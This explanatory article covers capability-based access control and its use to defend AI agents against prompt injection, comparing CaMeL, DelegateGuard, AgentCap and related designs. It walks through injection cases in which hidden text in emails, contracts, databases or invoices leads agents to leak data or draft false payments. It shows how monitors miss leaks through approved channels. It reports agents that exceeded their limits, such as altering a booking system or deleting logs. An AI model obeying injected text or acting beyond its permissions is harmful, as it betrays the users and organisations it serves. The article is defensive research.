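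Whether this counts against capabilities depends partly on the definition of a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues claim only that an attacker can't get a deputy to act on a resource by naming it, and Rajani and colleagues' result supports that. But Rajani and colleagues' definition also covers an attacker who influences the resource's contents.

### Can a capability system confine a program?

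Confinement means keeping information or authority inside a chosen group of programs. In 1984 Boebert argued that a pure capability system couldn't enforce two standard military rules: people with low clearance must not read secret files, and people with high clearance must not write to files that are less secret. The second rule stops secrets from leaking downwards. Suppose Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance. Boebert's attack works like this:

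1. Alice has a capability for writing to a low-level file. She stores a copy of the capability in that file.
2. Bob may read low-level files, so he reads the capability out of it.
3. Bob uses the capability to write secrets into the file, where Alice can read them.

The attack works only if anyone who can read data from a file can also read capabilities from it. Miller and colleagues point out that most capability systems separate the two operations. Such a system can let Bob read the file's text without letting him take a capability from it, so the attack fails at the second step.

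Object capabilities also limit who can give authority to whom. To give Bob a capability for a file, Alice needs a capability for the file and another for contacting Bob. If no chain of capabilities connects two groups of programs, neither group can create one. An administrator can therefore keep one group's authority from reaching Bob by ensuring that no program in that group has access to him.

KeyKOS confined programs with a mechanism called a factory. Hardy's 1986 patent, *Computer security system*, describes how a developer installs a program in a factory and then seals the factory, giving up nearly all access. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, a customer can then find out whether the programs the factory creates are secure. Researchers later proved that any system with separate controls on passing data and capabilities can enforce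 both confinement and Boebert's second rule.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

Critics also say that nobody can revoke a capability. If Alice gives Bob her capability for a file, she can't remove it from his list. But she can give him a capability for a forwarder instead, which is a small program that passes his requests on to the file:

1. Alice creates a forwarder with two parts. One accepts requests, and the other holds the capability for the file and works as a switch.
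2. She gives Bob a capability for the first part and keeps control of the switch.
3. Bob uses the forwarder as if it were the file.
4. When Alice turns off the switch, the forwarder drops its capability for the file. Bob still has his capability, but it no longer leads anywhere.

If Bob has shared his access with Ted, Ted loses it too, because Bob could only pass on the capability for the forwarder. Alice can create a separate forwarder for each person if she wants to be able to revoke their access individually. Redell described this method in 1974. Forwarding could slow a system down, but KeyKOS and a later system, EROS, reduced the delay by storing where each chain of forwarders led.

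Alice has to plan ahead, though. If she gives Bob her original capability, she can't revoke it by creating a forwarder later. With an access list, she could delete Bob's name.

Another criticism is that capabilities don't record who used them, so an investigator can't tell whom to blame. In the 2009 email about web security, Miller cites a protocol called Horton as the answer. Horton attaches an identity to requests, making it possible to log them and restrict a particular person's access.

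### Capabilities that anyone can copy

The objections about confinement and revocation are much stronger when a capability is a string of characters. A kernel can protect capabilities on its own machine, but they often have to travel between machines as ordinary data.

Amoeba, an operating system that ran across several machines, used strings of this kind. Each string identified a server and an object, listed the permitted actions and included a check value that worked like a password. Anyone who had a copy could use it. Boebert's attack works against such a system because reading a file's data also reveals any capabilities stored in it. Miller and colleagues accept this, but note that designers of some later systems with password-like capabilities found ways around the problem.

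Revocation is also clumsy. According to lecture slides from Stanford University (2026), the system has to change the object's check value, which cancels every copy at once. Everyone who should still have access then needs a new capability. Heiser likewise calls revocation hard when programs can copy capabilities as data, but easy when the kernel keeps them.

### Attenuation and macaroons

Attenuation means passing on a weaker version of an authority. In an example from Heiser, a program that can read, write to and share a file gives another program a read-only capability, so the second program can't write to the file or pass its access on.

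*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes bearer tokens for cloud services that support attenuation. Each macaroon can carry conditions, called caveats, that limit its authority. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add caveats but can't remove any.

This works because of a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code. Suppose a storage service keeps data in numbered chunks. It has a secret key K and gives a forum website a macaroon with the identifier id. If c₁ and c₂ are two conditions added later, the codes are:

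s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

A macaroon contains its identifier, its conditions and only the last code. The first version contains s₀ and permits everything. The forum adds the condition c₁, "only chunks 100 to 500", computes s₁ from it using s₀ as the key, and passes on the macaroon with s₁ in place of s₀. The next holder can add c₂, "only reading", in the same way, replacing s₁ with s₂. Whoever receives that version would need s₁ to remove the read-only condition, and they can't work out s₁ from s₂.

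When a request arrives, the service uses K to recompute the codes and confirm that nobody has changed the conditions, then checks the request against each of them. If A is the set of requests that the original macaroon permits and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies condition i, a macaroon with n conditions permits

A ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

Each condition added to a macaroon can narrow what it permits or leave it unchanged, but can't expand it. For instance, adding "only chunks 1 to 1,000" to a macaroon already limited to chunks 100 to 500 has no effect. The holder can also add a condition without contacting the service, whereas OAuth token exchange requires a request to an authorization server.

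A condition can require proof from a third party. The forum might let a user named Bob read chunk 235 only if a separate login service confirms that he is logged in. The login service issues the proof as another macaroon, which may last only seconds. The storage service doesn't need Bob's identity or any relationship with the login service. Short-lived proofs also make revocation easier, because Bob loses access soon after the login service stops issuing them.

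Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it for whatever its conditions allow. Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the secret key K, and anyone with K could forge new ones. A request also specifies the chunk separately from the macaroon, so a program that holds macaroons from two customers must choose the right one for each request. If it tried both, it could become a confused deputy.

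In a talk about macaroons, Madden (2024) says some reasons not to use them are that they have no formal standard and that the software library serving as an unofficial one is not widely liked.

### Two working systems

Tymshare began developing KeyKOS in 1975, and customers' programs were running on it by January 1983. KeyKOS grants access only through capabilities. Bomberger and colleagues explain that its kernel doesn't handle file names or check users' permissions, because a program that holds a capability may use it. A program without a capability for another program can't send it a message. A program can also give its clients capabilities with different rights. KeyKOS could run ordinary Unix programs by imitating Unix on top of its kernel.

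*Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, adds capabilities to Unix by extending file descriptors, the references that Unix programs already use for open files. After a program enters "capability mode", it can't leave the mode or open a file by its system-wide name. It can use only files it has already opened or that another program passes to it, with one addition: a capability for a folder lets it open files inside that folder, but not outside it. A program can make a weaker capability from one it holds, but not a stronger one.

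A two-line change was enough to put tcpdump, a program that inspects network traffic, into capability mode. For the web browser Chromium, Capsicum required about 100 lines, compared with 22,350 for the browser's equivalent protection on Windows. But Chromium's developers had already done much of the work by dividing the browser into separate parts. FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, now includes Capsicum.

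### Why aren't capabilities the default?

Some early projects failed for reasons that had little to do with capabilities. Lampson and Sturgis's team hoped Cal would serve 200 people at once, but it supported only about 15, and the project ran out of money in 1971. Lampson and Sturgis blame too many untested ideas, inexperienced management and not realising how much work remained after the team had built the kernel.

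Speed was a more lasting problem because capability systems usually consist of many small programs that exchange messages, and processor makers have optimised their chips for other kinds of work. Watson and colleagues say that commercial vendors largely chose faster designs with one large kernel. Capsicum avoids most of this slowdown by letting programs use files directly, and its system calls are typically only a few percent slower than the ordinary Unix versions.

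Existing software is probably a bigger obstacle. Most programs are written to open files by name whenever they need them. When Watson and colleagues put tcpdump into capability mode, it could no longer look up internet names, because the lookup code tried to open a settings file after the mode was already on. They had to switch to a different lookup service.

Watson and colleagues consider programming difficulty the largest problem with Capsicum and other methods that divide a program into isolated parts. A developer has to decide where to divide the program and what each part needs. Dividing the compression program gzip took 409 extra lines, about 16% of its code. The researchers also forgot at first to pass the user's chosen compression level to the isolated part, so it compressed files incorrectly.

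Miller also blames academic opinion, saying that influential papers repeatedly cited Boebert's claim as proof that capabilities couldn't work. Miller spent years campaigning for capabilities and may be biased, but *Capability Myths Demolished* does quote several papers that repeat the claim. Referees rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*.

Even supporters of capability systems saw unsolved problems. Shapiro, who developed EROS, concluded in 1999 that a fast capability system appeared possible, but he listed compatibility, administration by several parties and secure use across many machines as open questions. Hardy warned that adding capabilities to a conventional system could combine the disadvantages of both.

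The Stanford slides note that people readily accept capabilities under familiar names such as "file descriptors" or "Java pointers", and that Firefox's security relies on object capabilities within its programming language.

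## How well do capability designs work for AI agents?

Capabilities would have protected Hardy's compiler because its programmers decided in advance which one to use for each file. An AI agent makes that choice as it works, based on text that a stranger may have partly written. If an agent holds one capability for reading a user's mailbox and another for sending email, a stranger's email could cause the agent to read private messages with the first and send them out with the second. The agent's authority wouldn't be ambient, because it would select a capability for each action, but it would still use that authority for the wrong purpose.

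Something outside the model has to tie each capability to the user's task. CaMeL does this by fixing the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. DelegateGuard limits what one agent can pass to another, and AgentCap issues a new permission for each tool call.

| Design | Who creates the capability | What it contains | When software checks it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The software that runs the agent's plan | Where a piece of data came from and who may read it | Before each tool call | With the run |
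| DelegateGuard | Trusted software, based on the user's task; agents can then pass on weaker versions | Holder, purpose, kinds of data, operations, destinations and how far agents can pass it on | Before each action that moves data | When someone revokes it or the capability it came from |
| AgentCap | A policy engine, once it approves a proposed call | Agent, session, action, resource, stated purpose, expiry time and number of uses | Just before the tool runs | When it expires, runs out of uses or loses its validity through revocation |

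### CaMeL

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. Only the privileged model can use tools, and only the quarantined model reads outside text.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that DeepMind researchers found in Willison's earlier Dual LLM proposal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but text hidden in the notes could make it return an attacker's address. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker.

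CaMeL adds a check on where each value came from. If a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, it works like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address.
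3. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the email, which a stranger may have written.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and this address isn't one of them, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

An instruction in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anything read the email. The instruction can still change the address, so CaMeL also needs the policy.

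The DeepMind researchers call the tags capabilities, but the tags only describe data and don't give anyone access to a resource. The protection therefore depends on the policies that use them. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, points out that a series of steps can leak data even when the policies permit each step. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL has no natural way to express rules about a whole run, such as a rule that the agent must eventually send a receipt.

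### How well does CaMeL work?

In independent tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026, *CapLite*) ran it on the AgentDojo benchmark with 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded (0.14%), compared with 2,322 (16.7%) when the agents had no defence. The agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, down from 59.4% without it, and processed more than three times as much text.

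Small models often couldn't write a working program, which was part of the problem. For eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without one. Granite-4.2-8B did worst, failing in 68% of attempts because it returned no code.

Other tests found a similar pattern. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but was slightly less secure. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, using GPT-4o mini, an older low-cost model, CaMeL stopped every attack and completed about 30% of ordinary tasks.

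*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that turning on the policies halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed, to 37.5%. With the policies off, some attacks succeeded. A rival design, Randori, avoided most of the drop in completed tasks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, so the drop may be partly due to how CaMeL implements the idea.

CaMeL is harder to use with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its program has to allow in advance for every cookie banner, login page and failed click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that these programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo's tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the paper's version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

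One capability design, in which the agent follows a program of planned steps, had a weakness. If the program includes a step for closing cookie banners, an attacker can put a fake banner in an advertisement. The agent clicks on it and ends up on the attacker's website while still following the planned steps. Policies don't help much here, because a click could log in, delete a file or open a link, depending on where it lands.

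CaMeL's guarantees also don't hold when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and ran each one under CaMeL, without data policies. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the instruction as data. But the agent in charge put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to a third agent that sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a program that messaged Julie and emailed the data to the outsider.

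Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Using CaMeL on each agent without separate channels leaves only a small gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

### DelegateGuard

DelegateGuard (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that pass work to each other. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent passes the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains hidden text telling agents to send its most sensitive clauses to an outside address.

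1. Trusted software called an adapter creates the first capability from the user's task. It lets the main agent work with confidential contract text in order to summarise it, and send the text only to the user or to an internal destination.
2. The main agent creates a weaker capability for the formatting agent, which can change the text and send it only to the user.
3. The formatting agent reads the hidden text and tries to send the clauses to the outside address. A monitor outside the model refuses, because that address isn't among the capability's destinations.
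4. If the user cancels the task, the system revokes the main agent's capability and every capability that came from it. A formatting agent that wakes up later can no longer send anything.

As with macaroons, an agent can pass on less authority than it has but never more. Each capability also has a limit on how many more times agents can pass it on, and the limit falls each time they do.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five kinds of office work, including sorting email and reviewing code. When two small models read injected instructions, one attempted the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and the other in 44 of 45. The monitor blocked every attempt. All of these attempts exceeded the capability the agent held, so the result mostly confirms that the software enforces its rules as designed.

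In a longer test, agents could exchange messages and try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without a defence and in nine with DelegateGuard. With DelegateGuard, the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks, and each check took one or two microseconds.

In another test, a simple list of approved destinations stopped as many leaks as DelegateGuard. Three of 26 attacks leaked data with either defence, compared with 18 without any. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard stopped all ten, and the list stopped none.

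However, blocking the wrong kind of data depends on accurate labels. In the design, the software that fetches data labels it, but in the tests with 26 attacks, the monitor relied on the agent to declare what kinds of data it was sending. An agent under an attacker's influence could declare none, and the check would not block the data.

### Leaks through an approved destination

All nine leaks in the longer test happened during code review, where the agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor like theirs can't prevent such leaks. It checks who is acting, the purpose, the operation, the kinds of data the agent declares, the destination and whether the capability is still valid. It doesn't check the message's content or length.

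Let x stand for everything the monitor considers, and let m and m′ be two messages. The monitor's decision D ignores the message, so

D(x, m) = D(x, m′).

If the monitor can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret, it has to allow both or refuse both. It allows harmless comments because they are part of the agent's job, so it also allows the secret, and anyone who can see the comments can read it. Close's argument about the bank has the same form, since the bank's list couldn't distinguish between the two payments.

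This also explains why researchers could get data out of real products through pull requests and support tickets.

The problem disappears if outsiders can't see any of the approved destinations. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated all of them as internal, no data leaked. For destinations that outsiders can see, they recommend adding both an explicit, trusted decision about which data the agent may make public and a monitor that reads outgoing messages. They leave building this combination to future work.

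The second addition is hard to get right. A monitor that searched outgoing messages for a planted secret stopped every leak in the test with 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, which required the agent to send confidential information to someone entitled to have it. Detecting leaks would be harder in real use, because the monitor wouldn't have the exact text to search for.

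### AgentCap

AgentCap gives an agent no standing permission to use its tools. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe how it would handle a bank payment:

1. The agent proposes a payment and states a purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine compares the proposal with rules written by the developer. For example, the agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient can't come only from untrusted text.
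3. If the proposal passes every check, the engine issues a signed token. It allows this agent to make one payment in this session within 30 seconds.
4. A gateway verifies the token just before the payment tool runs.

The rules can also prevent an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together, such as access to customer records and the ability to send email outside the company.

An attacker can influence the stated purpose because the agent's model supplies it. The token also covers transfers from the account without naming the recipient. Stopping a payment to an attacker therefore depends on the check of where the agent got the recipient's details, which plays a similar role to ScopeGate's list of permitted accounts.

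AgentCap keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or suspicious action. After three, it is

0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.27,

which is low enough for AgentCap to revoke all the agent's permissions and isolate it. An honest mistake could be expensive under these settings. The example rule for payments requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal would stop the agent from paying anyone. By the paper's recovery formula, it would need 79 normal actions to get back above the threshold. An attacker who couldn't steal money might still be able to stop the agent from paying bills.

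Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Each cell shows the result without AgentCap, then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
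| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no attack. Issuing and verifying a token each took less than 0.1 milliseconds. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The main reason for caution about AgentCap's results is that its rules for AgentDojo were written by people who had already read the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. The rules were fixed before the tests were run, but a company wouldn't know in advance everything its employees will ask for. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o exploited gaps in the rules, such as a value that nobody had marked as sensitive. Others only tried to change the agent's written answer, which AgentCap doesn't check.

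### Who should write the permissions?

A small mistake in the permissions can undo these protections or block legitimate work. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to DelegateGuard's first capability, as someone might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor blocked all 45 legitimate tasks when they left out permission to send data.

**The user** knows what the task is for, and users differ in what they want to allow. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a rule that an agent may send passport details only to recognised airlines. This would be too strict for someone who books through a small travel company and too loose for someone who never wants to share their passport details. But users tend to grant too much when they face many requests, and detailed rules are hard to write even for experts. Willison has worked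 on application security for two decades and says he still does not fully understand Amazon's permission system.

The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, knows the tools and can have a specialist review the rules once for everyone. AgentCap includes software that checks the rules for mistakes. In one customer service policy, it found two conflicting rules that prevented the agent from ever deleting a customer. But an operator has to write the rules before knowing the request, so the rules may be broader than a particular task requires.

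A model could write permissions for each request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that this finally makes least privilege practical. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that permissions estimated this way can be too narrow or too broad.

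Xu and colleagues tested a defence called Progent by having the agent's own model write the policy and update it after each tool call. Attacks still succeeded on 14 of the 15 models, 676 times in all, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Among the Qwen3 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger ones followed injected instructions more often.

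Most of these models were small, so a leading model might write much better policies. Using a separate model that never reads outside text would still be safer, in line with Mellafe Zuvic's rule that a policy must not come from the output of the model it restricts.

Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, doesn't require anyone to write a policy. Ordinary software reads the tools' descriptions and identifies the values that determine whom or what an action affects, such as recipients and amounts. The agent can change something only if the user's request contains those values. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the agents processed less text than with no defence.

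But the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. Many failures came from poor planning by the small models, though the rule also has a drawback. If a user asks an agent to email whoever organised a meeting, the address is in the calendar, not the request, so CapLite has to ask the user to confirm it. CapLite also doesn't restrict the text of a message, so it can't ensure that an email to the right person contains only what that person should see.

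### Approval fatigue

Asking the user is sensible when the rules don't settle a case, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that CaMeL has this problem. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the problem to phone app permissions, where users often grant more access than an app needs.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and most relied on frequent requests for approval. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to give it in advance. None of the 21 research proposals they reviewed fully combined low effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model.

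One response is to ask only when data might reach someone new. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent answering email for a user named Alex. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. After the agent reads both messages, only people who could read both may see text based on them:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore needs Alex's approval before it sends Marco an answer. If Priya had copied Marco on the original message, the agent could reply without asking.

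Microsoft has released an experimental version of this system for developers. It labels data, as CaMeL does, instead of giving agents capabilities. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the system treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. An agent that reads outside email all day could therefore still produce many requests for approval.

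Another response is to have a second model approve actions. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, tested a small model as the approver for coding agents. It blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of legitimate actions. A stronger model would probably do much better, but it could approve actions it should block. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some actions that went too far when the user's request was ambiguous.

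Judging actions one at a time can also miss attacks in which each step is allowed and only the combination is harmful, no matter who judges them. Hegelich and colleagues tested an idealised policy that specified exactly which actions each task allowed, and it missed four of 12 attacks for this reason. A crude rule that locked the agent down after it read untrusted text blocked 10 of 12 legitimate jobs. Their own system, which tracks data from step to step, handled all 24 cases correctly, but they designed both the system and the tests.

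### How much usefulness do these designs cost?

Some of the lost usefulness should return as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that their separate channels tended to reduce usefulness less as the models got more capable, with only a modest loss for the strongest. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that many of CaMeL's failures came from small models writing broken programs.

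But better models can't remove all of the loss. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a list that a colleague emailed, a planner that never sees the email can't plan the steps. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of separating the two models. To follow the list, an agent has to let outside text choose its actions, which the separation prevents.

The permission checks add almost no delay. Most of the extra time and expense comes from running models more often. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 required extra computing, with 18 relying heavily on another language model.

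### Chrome's limits on websites

Google has built some of these ideas into a Chrome feature that Google Cloud calls auto browse. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the browser limits which websites the agent can use for each task. An agent shopping for a recipe's ingredients might need to read one site and fill a basket on another, but it doesn't need to open the user's bank account.

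A separate part of the system, which doesn't see untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant. The full design has one list of sites the agent can read and another of sites where it can also click and type. The first version had only the second list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. The agent can propose another site, but the part that controls the lists must approve it.

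A second model also reviews each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, a design that Parker says was partly inspired by CaMeL. Unlike in CaMeL, the main model reads web pages while it plans, so injected text can change the plan. The reviewing model can also make mistakes. Chrome therefore also tries to get the user's approval before making a purchase or sending a message.

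With this approach, users don't have to write any permissions, and an instruction injected on a recipe site would have trouble reaching their bank. It would do less against an attack like the one on GitHub, which stayed within a single website.

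## How do location, identity and capabilities compare on the same task?

Suppose a company installs an agent on a machine inside its network to help an accounts clerk. The agent reads the inbox where suppliers send invoices, summarises the invoices and drafts payments. The clerk checks each draft and sends the payment. The agent must never send a payment itself.

The company could control the agent's access in three ways.

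With location-based authorization, the mail server and the payment system accept every request from the internal network, so the agent can read any mailbox and send payments. The rule against sending payments exists only in its written instructions.

With identity-based authorization, the agent runs under a service account, and each request carries a token that names both that account and the clerk. A service allows an action only if both have permission for it. The clerk may draft and send payments. The agent's account may create and edit payment drafts but not send them. It may also read and send email, because other employees use the same agent to answer suppliers.

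With capabilities, trusted software gives the agent the three it needs at the start of each task: one to read new messages in the invoice inbox, one to create draft payments and one to return a summary to the clerk. All three expire when the task ends.

The second and third arrangements work only if the payment system treats drafting and sending as separate operations. If one permission covers both, the company has to put a small program that accepts only drafts in front of the payment system.

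| Event | Location | Identity | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider connects from the internet | Blocks the connection, unless a machine inside passes the request on | Refuses the request, because it has no valid token | Refuses the request, because it has no capability |
| An employee with few rights asks for a payment | Lets the agent send it | Refuses | Refuses if the employee has to start a separate task; otherwise lets the agent draft it |
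| An invoice contains a hidden instruction | Lets the agent send money and read any mailbox | Stops it from sending money, but lets it forward the clerk's email and draft a false payment | Stops it from sending money or email, but lets it draft a false payment |
| The agent makes an honest mistake | Lets it send the wrong payment | Lets it draft the wrong payment or spoil another draft | Lets it draft the wrong payment |
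| Someone steals a token | Uses no token, but gives any machine inside full access | Gives the thief whatever the clerk and the agent may both do, until the token expires | Gives the thief invoices and new drafts until the task ends, if the capability is a string that anyone can copy |

### Outsiders and colleagues

The network boundary is most effective against an outsider. A firewall drops the outsider's connection before it reaches the payment system, so the outsider can't exploit a flaw in the system's login code. Tokens and capabilities don't give that protection if the company leaves the service open to the internet.

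A network boundary fails completely once a machine inside it forwards an outsider's request, as in request forgery. Systems that check identity or capabilities would still refuse the forwarded request, unless the forwarding machine attached its own credentials.

Now suppose a warehouse worker, who has no access to invoices or payments, asks the agent to pay a friend. With location-based authorization, the agent can make the payment. The worker may not need the agent, since the worker's own computer is on the same network. With identity-based authorization, the payment system rejects the request because the worker may not draft or send payments.

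Capabilities are less straightforward here because a capability doesn't record who asked. If the worker starts a new task, the trusted software has to look up the worker's permissions before it issues any capabilities, which is an identity check. If the worker can message the clerk's running task, the agent can create drafts for the worker using a capability it already has. The company therefore has to keep each person's tasks separate.

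The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

### The hidden instruction

An outsider who can't connect to the internal network can still email an invoice. With location-based authorization, an instruction in that invoice could get the agent to send money immediately. The network boundary doesn't prevent this because the agent and the payment system are both inside it. The boundary can stop the agent from contacting an attacker's server directly, but the agent can still send data out through the company's mail server.

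In the identity arrangement, the payment system rejects the payment because the agent's account lacks that permission, even though the clerk has it. But the clerk and the agent are both allowed to read the clerk's mailbox and send email, so the agent can forward confidential messages to a stranger. The capability arrangement also prevents this because the agent has no capability for sending email or for reading anything outside the invoice inbox.

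All three arrangements let the agent draft a payment to the attacker's account. The agent's job is to copy account numbers from invoices into drafts, so it is using the correct capability for its intended operation, even though the attacker supplied the account number.

The clerk might catch the false number, but the same invoice can influence what the agent tells the clerk. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a similar case in which an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory, the assistant reports that a supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The clerk's review helps only if the clerk checks the account number against a source other than the agent's summary, such as the supplier's existing record.

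### Mistakes and theft

An agent can do damage without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about a user who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

The invoice agent might misread $1,250 as $125,000, or decide that an overdue invoice is urgent enough to pay at once. With location-based authorization, it can send that payment. With identity-based authorization or capabilities, the mistake results in a bad draft, which the clerk can delete. Capabilities also protect a colleague's drafts, because the agent can create drafts but not edit existing ones. A carefully written role could do the same if the payment system has a separate permission for editing.

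Location-based authorization has no token to steal. An attacker has to take control of a machine on the network, but then has the same access as the agent.

In the identity arrangement, a thief may need only a stolen bearer token to use the mail server and payment system. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post, recommends tying tokens to a secret key, for example with the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) standard. The network boundary also helps if the mail server and payment system accept connections only from inside, because a thief elsewhere would have to get into the network before using the token.

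The invoice agent contacts services on other machines, so its capabilities would probably be strings too. A thief who copied them could read invoices and create drafts until the task ended, which is much less access than the clerk's whole mailbox would give. But this advantage depends on tasks ending. If the agent watches the inbox all year as a single task, the company has to replace the capabilities regularly, perhaps every hour.

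### What does each arrangement cost?

| Cost | Location | Identity | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with existing systems | Works with almost any service | Uses standard login systems, but services have to check both the clerk and the agent | Usually needs new software in front of existing services |
| Revocation | Disconnect the machine or change the network rules | Disable an account; issued tokens may work until they expire | End the task, if the designers built a way to cancel its capabilities |
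| Audit | Shows which machine connected | Shows who acted, and for whom | Shows what the task had permission to do |
| Administration | A few broad rules | Roles for people and agents, which need regular review | A set of permissions for each kind of task |
| Speed | Almost no delay | May need a request to an authorization server | A quick check for each call |

The main reason to start with identity is that it fits existing systems. NIST's post says that many uses of agents can rely on authorization methods companies already have. But Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that standard policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar evaluate one request from one principal at a time. They have no built-in way to represent a chain from the clerk to the agent to a second agent, or to account for what the agent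 read earlier. Tallam would keep these engines and add the missing parts around them, which takes less work than replacing them.

The three approaches handle revocation differently when the clerk leaves the company. With location-based authorization, nothing changes, because the agent's machine still has an approved address. With identity, disabling the clerk's account stops new tokens from being issued. With capabilities, someone has to know which running tasks got their authority from the clerk in order to revoke it. DelegateGuard keeps that record, but a simpler system might not.

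For audit, the company needs both an identity log and a capability log. The identity log could show that the invoice agent created a draft for the clerk, and the capability log could show that the task had permission to create drafts until five o'clock. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and challenge it afterwards. They found that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. The identity log helps trace the draft to the clerk, and the capability log helps confirm that creating it was within what the clerk delegated. Neither log shows which email supplied the account number, so the company also has to record where the agent got its data.

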